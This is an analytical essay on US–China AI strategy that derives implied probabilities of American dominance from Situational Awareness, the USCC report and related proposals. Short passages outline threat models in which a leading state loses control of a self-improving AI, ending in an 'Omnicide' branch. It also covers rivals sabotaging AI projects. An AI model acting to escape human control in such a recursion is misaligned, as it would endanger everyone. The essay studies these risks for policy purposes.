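# The odds of American AI dominance implied by four strategy proposals

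## How a policy proposal can imply odds it does not state

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much American writing about it since 2024 concerns strategy, above all whether the United States can get there before China and what getting there first would be worth. Four texts from 2024 and 2025 have been especially influential in that debate. They give the United States different advice, but each relies on a forecast about whether America or its allies can come to dominate through AI. None of the texts gives that forecast as one overall probability, so a reader who wants a number has to infer it from their claims and recommendations. These implied odds are usually a range.

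### The four texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024) for readers outside the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, who he believed understood what was coming. OpenAI had fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched the 165-page series alongside an investment fund for the same technology. He mainly advises protecting an existing American lead, first by securing the AI laboratories against Chinese espionage.

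Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for national security. All twelve members voted to approve the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which they sent to the leaders of both chambers on November 19, 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A national AGI project is a government-led or government-directed effort of this kind.

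In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay for general readers. Most of it is about the good that AI might do in medicine and economic development. In a section on peace and governance, he recommends an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies gains AI superiority and offers the benefits to countries that join it.

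The fourth text, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), warns governments and national security specialists against a bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seeks dominance. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and advise the United States to maintain it.

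### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The proposals do not all use the term this way. The Commission starts with roughly this definition but adds that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. Amodei dislikes the term and writes instead about "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The odds of being first to the Commission's AGI can therefore differ from the odds of being first to Amodei's powerful AI.

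A lead is how far one country's AI capability is ahead of another's, measured in months or years. An allied lead is one held by a US-led coalition of democracies. A two-year lead means a much larger gap in capability when progress is fast, as Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote to his chapter on China. He also measures the Western advantage in terms of computing power, guessing that better algorithms may come to equal a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger.

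An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner judges that automated researchers could probably fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish the explosion from the "intelligence recursion" that might lead to it. The recursion is fully autonomous AI research and development, which they illustrate with 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher working at 100 times human pace. It becomes an explosion only if the cycles run fast enough and do not soon level off.

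A decisive advantage is a military and economic position so strong that no rival can resist it. Nuclear weapons make this standard hard to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overcomes those deterrents. AI might well give a state subnuclear dominance without a strategic monopoly.

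### Forecasts, conditionals and policy claims

Arguments about AI and American power run together three kinds of claim. A forecast is about what will happen: the United States will lead. A conditional links one event to another: whoever leads will dominate. A policy claim is about the effect of a measure: tighter laboratory security raises the chance of leading. With L for an American lead, D for American dominance and a vertical bar for "given", the three look like this:

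- forecast: P(L) is high
- conditional: P(D | L) is high
- policy claim: P(L | measure) is greater than P(L | no measure)

Each can be true while the others are false. For example, superintelligence might give total dominance to a country other than the United States, and better security might slightly improve the odds of an American lead but still leave them poor.

A heading in Aschenbrenner's chapter on China reads, "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage." A reader can easily mistake this conditional for a forecast. Someone in Washington who assumes that American laboratories are ahead will take it to mean that the United States is going to have a decisive military advantage. But "whoever" includes China, and the sentence would be just as true if China were certain to win. Aschenbrenner relies on the conditional applying to either country, because it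 also explains why he fears a Chinese lead. The word "will" makes the mistake easier because it sounds like a prediction, though here it expresses how tightly leading and dominating are connected.

His actual forecast comes later in the chapter and is more guarded. "By default, I expect Western labs to be well ahead," he writes, but he adds that unless the labs lock down very soon, he expects China to steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities. These are two forecasts, one for each policy, so the probability of an American lead in Situational Awareness depends on which policy the country follows. The same is true of the other proposals, and any figure for P(L) therefore needs a stated assumption about policy.

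A single sentence can also be both a forecast and a recommendation. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), highlighted his line that superintelligence "will be the United States' most important national defense project". It is worded as a prediction, though most readers will also take it as a recommendation. A reader can accept either without the other, since a critic might expect Washington to treat superintelligence this way and still think it a terrible mistake.

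### Four steps to dominance

Dominance is itself a compound event. For the United States to reach it by way of a lead in AI, four things have to happen:

1. The United States is ahead. (For the entente, the coalition is ahead.)
2. Rivals do not stop it, whether by sabotage or by open attack.
3. It keeps control of its own AI.
4. The AI yields decisive power.

The probability of the whole is a product:

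P(dominance) = P(ahead) × P(not stopped | ahead) × P(control | ahead, not stopped) × P(decisive power | ahead, not stopped, in control)

Hendrycks and colleagues draw much the same thing as a tree of outcomes for an American superintelligence project. The tree forks on whether China sabotages the project, which country outpaces the other, whether the leader controls the recursion, and whether it creates a superweapon. They put sabotage first, but the order doesn't change the product as long as each probability takes account of the forks before it. The chance that the United States misses dominance is not the chance that China achieves it, because some branches end with neither country dominant. If the United States outpaces China but loses control of the recursion, the branch ends in "Omnicide", and if it keeps control but gets no superweapon, in "Escalation". Hendrycks and colleagues put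 no numbers on the branches.

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps because the steps influence one another, and multiplying separate estimates gives the wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a 50 percent chance of being ahead, and that rivals would stop it in 40 percent of the cases where it is ahead and in none where it is behind. Rivals then stop it in 20 percent of all cases. An analyst who multiplies 50 percent by the overall 80 percent chance of being left alone gets 40 percent for the first two steps together. The right answer is 50 percent times 60 percent, or 30 percent, because the second probability should count only the cases where the United States is ahead.

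A longer lead can raise the odds at some steps and lower them at others. Aschenbrenner wants a "healthy" lead of about two years partly for safety, because the leader could then pause for, say, six months during an intelligence explosion to get more assurance that its systems are under control. A two-month lead would leave no time for that, so a longer lead raises the odds at step three. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right, a longer lead lowers the odds at step two.

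The assumed speed of the intelligence explosion creates a similar tension between steps three and four. Situational Awareness says a lead of only months might be decisive if the explosion is rapid. Hendrycks and colleagues think people are most likely to lose control when AI recursively improves itself at full speed. Anyone who assumes a fast explosion to justify a high probability at step four should therefore accept a lower one at step three, or explain why not.

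### From words to ranges

The four proposals mostly express their estimates in words. American intelligence agencies have long had the same problem, and Sherman Kent, a founder of the CIA's analytic tradition, gave the classic advice about it in *Words of Estimative Probability*. He wrote that analysts judging the chance of a Soviet attack must first decide how likely it is, then draft language that conveys that exact judgment. Someone reading a policy proposal for its odds has to work backwards from the language to the estimate, without knowing whether the author ever made one.

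Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same seven probability ranges.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
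| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To prevent confusion, analysts may not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

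The scale has limits even inside the agencies. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief found it cumbersome and put the chance that analysts use it below 30 percent. Everyday usage also differs slightly from the official bands. In a survey of analysts and policy officers in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, the most common reading of "unlikely" was 20 percent, at the edge of the directive's band, while "likely" was 70 and "will" was 100. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the others never agreed to use the scale, so it is only a reasonable guide to how a careful Washington reader would interpret them. The ranges also widen quickly when combined, so four steps that are each "likely" multiply out to anything from 9 to 41 percent.

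"Could" and "plausible" are not on the scale, and neither implies a particular probability. "Could" only rules out impossibility, so "it could rain tomorrow" fits a 3 percent chance of rain as well as a 90 percent one. "Plausible" means that a story is coherent. The directive tells analysts to examine "plausible alternative hypotheses", especially where low-probability events might have large effects, which would make no sense if "plausible" meant "probable". Even "strikingly plausible", Aschenbrenner's phrase for AGI by 2027, shows only that he takes the date seriously, not whether he would bet on it at even odds. The survey respondents did most often read "may" as 50 percent, though with less agreement than on "will", and many of them probably meant only that they did not know.

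Converting a proposal's wording into odds gives patchy results, as Aschenbrenner's claims about step four show. He writes that the advantage from superintelligence "seems likely" to be decisive even against a nuclear deterrent, which converts to 55 to 80 percent. On the easier question of whether a lead of one to three years would match the American edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, he writes "could", which doesn't convert to a number. A few paragraphs later he writes that a couple of years "would mean complete dominance", which sounds like certainty. If the nuclear and Gulf War passages concern the same lead, beating a conventional army must be at least as probable as beating a nuclear one, so the easier claim must have a probability of at least 55 percent.

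### Why advice fixes only a range

When a proposal's wording doesn't indicate the odds, its recommendation is some evidence of them, since people seldom urge a costly measure that they think is hopeless. The evidence is weak, however, because advice depends on values as well as probabilities. Two members of Congress could vote for the same national AGI project even though their forecasts are 65 points apart. The first might think the project would raise the chance of American dominance from 70 to 80 percent, and want the economic growth. The second might think it would raise the chance from 5 to 15 percent, and vote yes because she considers a world under Chinese AI power close to the worst thing that could happen.

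Amodei comes close to the second case. He recommends the entente while writing that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". On the official scale, "not likely" would mean a chance below 55 percent, but "perhaps" means he does not commit even to that upper limit. The passage does show that he can recommend a strategy without expecting it to succeed.

Rejecting a strategy is just as ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American bid for monopoly partly because they expect rivals to sabotage it, which would lower its odds of success. They also think states should keep the risk of losing control of AI near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Someone with that standard would reject the project even at a 90 percent chance of success if the remaining 10 percent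 included a real possibility of losing control.

Intelligence analysts are required to keep policy preferences from influencing their judgments. Policy advocates are under no such rule, and they have a reason to understate the odds of American dominance without their proposed measure and overstate them with it. Their advice mostly rules out very low or very high odds. Someone who urges the country to protect its lead can hardly believe that the lead is already lost or that nothing threatens it.

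## Situational Awareness: America can win if it secures its lead

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the United States was ahead in AI and was about to give its lead away. In his chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", he explains why the lead matters, and in chapters on laboratory security and on a government AGI project he explains how to keep it. He forecasts that America will keep a comfortable lead if the laboratories protect their secrets, and that China will catch up or pull ahead if they don't.

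### From faster research to military dominance

Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that automated researchers might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He puts that progress at five or more orders of magnitude, which means a given amount of computing could do at least 100,000 times as much. This would produce superintelligence. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then work on weapons as well as AI, and a century of military progress might take less than ten years.

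Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders, but the US-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

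Situational Awareness argues that a short lead in AI would become a decisive one in war because superintelligence would compress a century of progress into less than a decade. At more than ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would open a gap in military technology at least as wide as the one in the 1991 Gulf War. The argument depends entirely on that pace, since a three-year lead would be worth only nine years of progress if superintelligence merely tripled the speed of military research.

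The analogy omits the step from research to weapons. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its troops, but a lead in superintelligence is at first only a lead in research. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply quickly, with economic growth in the tens of percent a year, though he calls this "plausible" and concedes that unknown frictions could slow it down. The Gulf War also had a limited aim, to drive an army out of Kuwait. The United States had at least as large a technological advantage over the Taliban, and it left Afghanistan in 2021 without having won. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead helps beat a conventional army in the open, but much weaker evidence that it brings dominance in general.

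Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid, since that might be all that separates roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The leading country might not need many factories in that case. He imagines hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, small drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, and engineered bioweapons.

### The two branches

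In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects Western laboratories to be well ahead by default because they employ much of the key talent and made all the recent breakthroughs. He puts little weight on an American advantage in computing. He estimated that Chinese-made AI chips had only two to three times worse performance per dollar than Nvidia's. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he finds it "quite plausible" that China will outbuild the United States in the largest training clusters. The lead he expects therefore consists mostly of algorithms, which a rival can steal.

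China could erase America's lead by stealing either the algorithmic secrets or the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model. With the secrets, China could train equivalent models itself, and *Situational Awareness* argues that someone could pass on the essentials in a one-hour call. With the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind. The chapter *Lock Down the Labs* predicted that the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The weights become worth stealing later, but the paper expects the infrastructure to protect them to take years to develop.

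| Claim | His wording | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Western laboratories stay well ahead by default | "I expect" | above 50% |
| Their algorithmic edge equals a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger | "may well be" | no fixed value |
| Without a very rapid lockdown, China steals the algorithms and matches the US | "I expect" | above 50% |
| Key breakthroughs leak to China within 12–24 months | "we will leak" | near certainty |
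| A lead of one to three years matches the Gulf War gap | "could" | no fixed value |
| Months of lead are decisive if the explosion is rapid | "it's plausible" | no fixed value |
| Superintelligence could take out a nuclear deterrent preemptively | "seems likely" | 55–80% |
| Some form of government AGI project exists by 2027/28 | "we'll get" | near certainty |
| The US and China reach a good enough safety treaty | odds "seem slim" | probably below 20% |

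Only "likely" comes from the intelligence agencies' scale. The other figures are ordinary readings of Aschenbrenner's words, and the near certainties are probably too high. He explained in an interview that "a lot of the time I'm trying to tell the modal story" (quoted in Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). The modal story is the most likely course of events, which can still be improbable. If three independent steps each have a 70 percent chance, the most likely story is that all three happen, but its probability is only 34 percent.

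Aschenbrenner comes closest to giving numbers when he relays a security expert's estimate. The expert thought that if China made stealing the AGI weights its top priority, it would "likely" succeed even against a crash program by private companies, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance down to single digits. If "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, the weights stay safe in 20 to 45 percent of cases under private security and in more than 90 percent under a government project. If we also assume, for illustration, that the United States has an 80 percent chance of staying ahead with the weights safe and no chance once China gets them, its overall chance of leading is 16 to 36 percent with private security and 73 to 79 percent with a government project. Aschenbrenner doesn't do this calculation, but on his premises the odds depend mostly on whether the government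 steps in.

His advice therefore makes sense only if America could either keep or lose its lead. If China were certain to catch up, or unable to, a lockdown would slow American research for nothing. Aschenbrenner argues against people on each side. He thinks those who believe that export controls on chips have neutered China are complacent. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China already downloads all American AI research every night, which would make it pointless to protect current secrets. Aschenbrenner is hopeful because he thinks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) probably doesn't yet take AGI seriously enough to spy with full force, so for now the laboratories only have to stay ahead of the spying they actually face.

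Tighter security would also slow research. Aschenbrenner says America would do better to work at 90 percent of its present speed and keep its lead than to lose the whole lead to theft. At that speed, two years of lockdown would set research back about two and a half months. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to stop a state would slow research a lot more. If it halved the speed, two years of lockdown would set research back a year, which is half of the lead he wants. That might still be worthwhile, but only if theft is likely without such security.

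### Why two years and not two months

Aschenbrenner thinks finishing narrowly ahead of China would be close to failure. He calls it a probable "pyrrhic victory", because both countries would have raced through the intelligence explosion without stopping to check whether their systems were safe. He wants America to have a lead long enough to allow a pause. After a six-month safety pause, a country that started two years ahead would still lead by 18 months, while one that started two months ahead would be four months behind. A long lead would also leave time to develop defenses against newly invented weapons, or for officials to think before they decide.

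The proposal therefore depends on the chance that America leads by about two years. That must be lower than the chance that it leads at all, but we can't tell how much lower from Aschenbrenner's "well ahead". Security is also useful even if the United States would have won without it, because it might turn a lead of weeks into one of years.

It is also hard to use a lead over China to slow down if several American companies share that lead. A company that stops for six months to check its systems may lose its market to an American competitor, however far behind China is. Aschenbrenner cites this problem as one of his arguments for putting the government in charge.

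He doesn't think a treaty could buy the same time. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. With AI, a country that cheated for a few months might gain an unbeatable advantage, and each side would fear that the other was about to try. He thinks an AI treaty would be extremely unstable, at least until one side has clearly won.

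### The offer to China and the danger before it

He would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a ban on proliferation. He expects China to agree because it will know it can't win. The deal is partly meant to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western efforts.

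The offer to China has to come when the American lead is obvious but not yet overwhelming. Before then, China may still hope to win. Waiting longer risks an attack, because the signs that China has lost will also show that it has little time left to act. Situational Awareness warns in a footnote that everyone will have a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy turns them into a physical advantage, such as impenetrable missile defense.

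China would also have to trust the promise. Aschenbrenner rejects treaties because a party can break out and win, and after an American victory only America could do that. If China accepted, it would have no way to enforce noninterference against a country with complete military dominance. He doesn't say what would make the promise credible. Accepting may still be better for China than the alternatives, but a government that doubted the promise would have more reason to strike while it could.

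*Situational Awareness* therefore forecasts that America will be ahead, but not that it will dominate. It says there is "a real chance" that the last stage of the race will play out during a world war, with Taiwan as the obvious trigger, and that the outcome would then be unpredictable.

### The Project as forecast and as recommendation

Situational Awareness predicts that the government will take over AGI development whether anyone likes it or not. In the chapter *The Project*, his name for this national effort, Aschenbrenner calls that main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He doesn't expect literal nationalization. The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and the venture would relate to the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Britain,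 Japan, South Korea and NATO members would join through a pact like the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb, so the lead would belong to an alliance under American command.

He also thinks the project should happen, because only the government could stop an all-out Chinese spying effort. He considers it reckless to leave what may be the most powerful weapon in history to "random CEOs", and he trusts courts, Congress and the military chain of command more than a company board. But he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and he says perhaps nobody is up to the task.

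The odds depend partly on whether the government project is inevitable or only recommended. If it is inevitable, recommending it can affect only its timing and quality, which Aschenbrenner emphasizes. He says the government should start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion instead of in the middle of it. If the project isn't inevitable, his recommendation is more urgent, but his forecast of an American lead is weaker because it relies on the project for security.

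In 2024, Situational Awareness predicted that algorithmic secrets would leak by mid-2026 at the latest and that The Project, the government-led effort to build AGI, would begin between late 2026 and 2028. On that schedule, the government would take over too late to protect the breakthroughs unless private companies improved their own security first. The paper says companies could protect themselves against ordinary espionage but weren't trying to.

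### The political forecasts to December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US-China Commission had already recommended one in November 2024, and by February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In November 2025, President Trump made the same comparison in his executive order on the Genesis Mission, which put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science.

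Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's institutional forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found no merger of the laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. The administration loosened export controls, agreeing to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China subject to a 25 percent levy. Dubach gives Aschenbrenner partial credit for the growth of defense contracting, including a $200 million Pentagon contract for Anthropic, though the government had not taken charge of the laboratories.

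The policy of autumn 2026 was similar. When the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord on September 29, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and leaves the companies largely to police themselves. Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member, which fits the forecast that the national security state would get involved. But the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office are also members, and the group's job is to coordinate. Trump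 had not said what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). At the end of October, Ackerman was still arguing for a government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

The forecast about espionage is harder to score. Chinese spies targeted AI companies, according to a New Yorker article that Varun (2026) quotes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*. That doesn't show that they stole any secrets, but a successful theft of algorithms might leave no public trace. Dubach thinks China closed much of the gap by reading papers and reverse engineering rather than stealing weights.

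The forecast of a government project by 2027/28 could still come true by the end of 2028, but this evidence makes "we'll get" look too confident. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030, but in his November 2026 letter to investors he wrote of "full-on superintelligence in 2028", as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Security would have to improve very quickly to meet that date. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a leader of a 40-person cross-industry task force said it aimed to make the highest security level an option for American laboratories within three years. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country close to superintelligence but years from adequate security would have to choose between pressing ahead, which would hand its work to China, and waiting, which would risk its lead.

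### Objections to the timeline

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that predicting AGI by 2027 required several leaps of faith. He wrote that language models could not reason, citing a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent. He also expected high-quality training data to run short and saw no way to stop models from making things up.

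Much of this is now out of date. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, about three months after Aschenbrenner published. By May 2026 the best score on a hard graduate-level science test had risen from 60 to 94 percent. Dubach notes that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which makes running out of text less of a worry. AI is also speeding up AI research, as Aschenbrenner said it would. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, the evaluation group METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. Aschenbrenner cites the figure in his investor letter, written just after his fund lost 65 percent in a quarter. He has an obvious financial interest in such claims, but it was METR that made the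 estimate.

Kannegieter's point about policy is stronger. If leaders believe that a contest for survival will end in three years, they can justify almost anything. An extra decade would allow time for safety research and for building trust between governments. Aschenbrenner can reply that the laboratories should start the lockdown now on either schedule, because strong security takes years to build. But that argument doesn't justify an emergency national project, which makes much less sense if AGI is 15 years away.

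### Objections to the national framing

Dubach raises a more damaging problem for the security branch, which is that AI algorithms have no bottleneck like the one that let governments control nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and governments could control both. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it came close to matching o1 on a small budget and, by Dubach's account, without stealing anything that a lockdown would have protected. If China can reproduce American methods within months through its own research, better security hardly changes the odds of a lead.

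Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this. He thought rivals had kept up so far because research was published openly, and he expected the gap to widen once the leading laboratories stopped publishing. Reproducing a method also takes longer than stealing it, and a rival that is always some months behind hasn't caught up. But a lead of some months is shorter than the two years he asks for, so the measured gap between American and Chinese models is what matters.

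Gibbons objects to the comparison with nuclear weapons for a different reason. A nuclear launch is one leader's decision, while much of the harm from AI comes from people misusing models after companies release them. Beating China would not by itself remove that danger. Aschenbrenner would say that victory would let America impose rules on everyone else, which is a reasonable answer if the victory is as complete as he expects.

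Another complaint is that he makes a dangerous race more likely by treating superintelligence as a matter of national survival. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his account "performative" for this reason. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. So far, Washington has adopted the language of such a project much more readily than it has pursued one.

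Aschenbrenner responds that China would take AGI seriously anyway, because nobody can hide trillion-dollar clusters and rapidly growing AI revenue. He is probably right that this would happen eventually. But his hope for American security is that the CCP hasn't yet committed its full espionage effort, and few things would push it to do so faster than a national project the United States openly launched to win. Any estimate of how much such a project would raise the odds of an American lead has to subtract the effect of the extra Chinese effort it would provoke.

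## The US–China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund one. The commission is part of the legislative branch and can only advise. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken explains that Congress created it around the time of the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, because lawmakers wanted to monitor China afterwards. It usually holds six hearings a year, each led by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes its recommendations.

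The unanimous vote for the 2024 report is weak evidence that the 12 commissioners shared a forecast about AI. They voted on the whole document, which also covers online shopping, the Middle East and Hong Kong, so the vote shows only that none of them disliked the AGI proposal enough to reject the entire report.

### Contracts and priority orders

The Commission wants a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and names two measures. The first would give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a longer commitment would let a company start building a large data center knowing the government would keep paying.

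The second measure is a "DX rating" for items in the AI ecosystem. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government give defense orders priority. A supplier that can't fill every order on time must fill those rated DX first, then those rated DO, then ordinary commercial ones. The Pentagon keeps DX for its most urgent programs. In 2007, for example, it gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to Iraq.

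A DX rating could get an AGI project its chips, transformers and cooling equipment sooner. But priority only helps if most other orders lack it, and "the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include nearly everything that American AI companies buy. The rating would also do little to ease the tightest bottleneck, the supply of the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and American priority orders don't bind a factory in Taiwan.

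Neither measure addresses security. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project and kept its sites secret, but when Kuiken defended the proposal to Axios in early 2025, he emphasized that the bomb and the moon landing both depended on contracts with industry. He said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project mainly because he thought only the government could keep Chinese spies out. If he is right, a program with more money but no strict security would pay for research that China then steals.

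### A race that America was already leading

The supporting evidence is in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report. The Commission writes there that the two countries are "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a group, including batteries, where China has a clear advantage. But in AI specifically, the Commission puts the United States ahead in most of what matters.

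| Ingredient | The Commission's assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The US and like-minded countries lead; Chinese firms are about five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips |
| Computing power | The US leads |
| Cloud services | The US leads; its three largest providers have 67% of the world market, against about 8% for China's three largest |
| AI models | The US leads |
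| Data | Each country has some advantages |

The Commission comes closest to a forecast when it writes that China, on its own, is "not likely to catch up at scale" in high-end AI chips with current technology. If "not likely" means "unlikely", the chance is at most 45 percent on the intelligence agencies' scale, though the Commission doesn't say over what period. It also expects export controls to help America keep its lead in computing power. But the forecast is about chips, and a shortage that holds back Chinese companies might not hold back the Chinese military, because the Commission says national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing that the commercial market does.

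The Commission gives no probability that the United States will reach AGI first, no date for AGI and no estimate of how much its program would help.

### What the advice requires

A program like this is worth having if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

where p₀ is the chance of being first without the program, p₁ is the chance with it, V is how much better it is to be first than second, and C is the cost, including any added danger. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so a commissioner could vote for the program while expecting China to win.

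The case would be weaker, however, if America were already very likely to be first. Someone who put that chance at 98 percent could expect any program to add at most two percentage points, so V would have to be very large to justify a national effort.

V doesn't have to include dominance either. The Commission expects whoever leads in key technologies to "tip the balance of power" and collect economic benefits for decades. Those are good reasons to want to be first, but a country can gain a great deal of power and still face rivals who can resist it. The original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly on atomic bombs until 1949, yet the Soviet Union consolidated its control of Eastern Europe in those years.

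The Commission's recommendation addresses the first of the four steps to dominance, being ahead. To work out the Commission's odds of American dominance, a reader would have to supply the chances that China doesn't stop the project, that the government can control what it builds, and that AGI brings decisive power.

### Whether China was racing

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. By Lovely's count, the Commission mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that America race to build it. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aims for world leadership by 2030. But its target for the AI industry was about $190 billion in today's money, which Lovely considers an ordinary ambition for industrial growth. He compares Helberg's claim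 to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

Lovely also found basic technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, but these don't affect the strategic argument much. His complaint about the definition of AGI is more important, because matching people and surpassing the sharpest human minds are different milestones, possibly years apart, and the country that reaches the first might not be the first to reach the second.

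The lack of public evidence doesn't prove that China had no AGI program. China would have reason to hide one, and the Commission receives classified briefings, some of which it reports only in a classified annex. But later testimony supports Lovely. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines, partly because of constraints on their industry. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, and DeepSeek openly says so, but that is different from a national crash program.

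Kuiken's defense in the Axios interview doesn't depend on evidence of a Chinese program. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said he would worry more about America being complacent while China surged ahead. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, and DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made it more persuasive.

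It also changes the implied odds. If China may be much closer than it looks, America's chance of being first without a program is lower than the Commission's own chapter suggests, and a program has more room to help. If Lovely is right, America's chance is already better and a program adds less. It might even do harm by persuading Beijing to start the race that the commissioners feared. Suppose a program would raise America's chance from 75 to 85 percent if China kept to its present effort, but lower it to 70 percent if China responded with its own program. In the second case, America would have spent money on a program that reduced its chance by five points.

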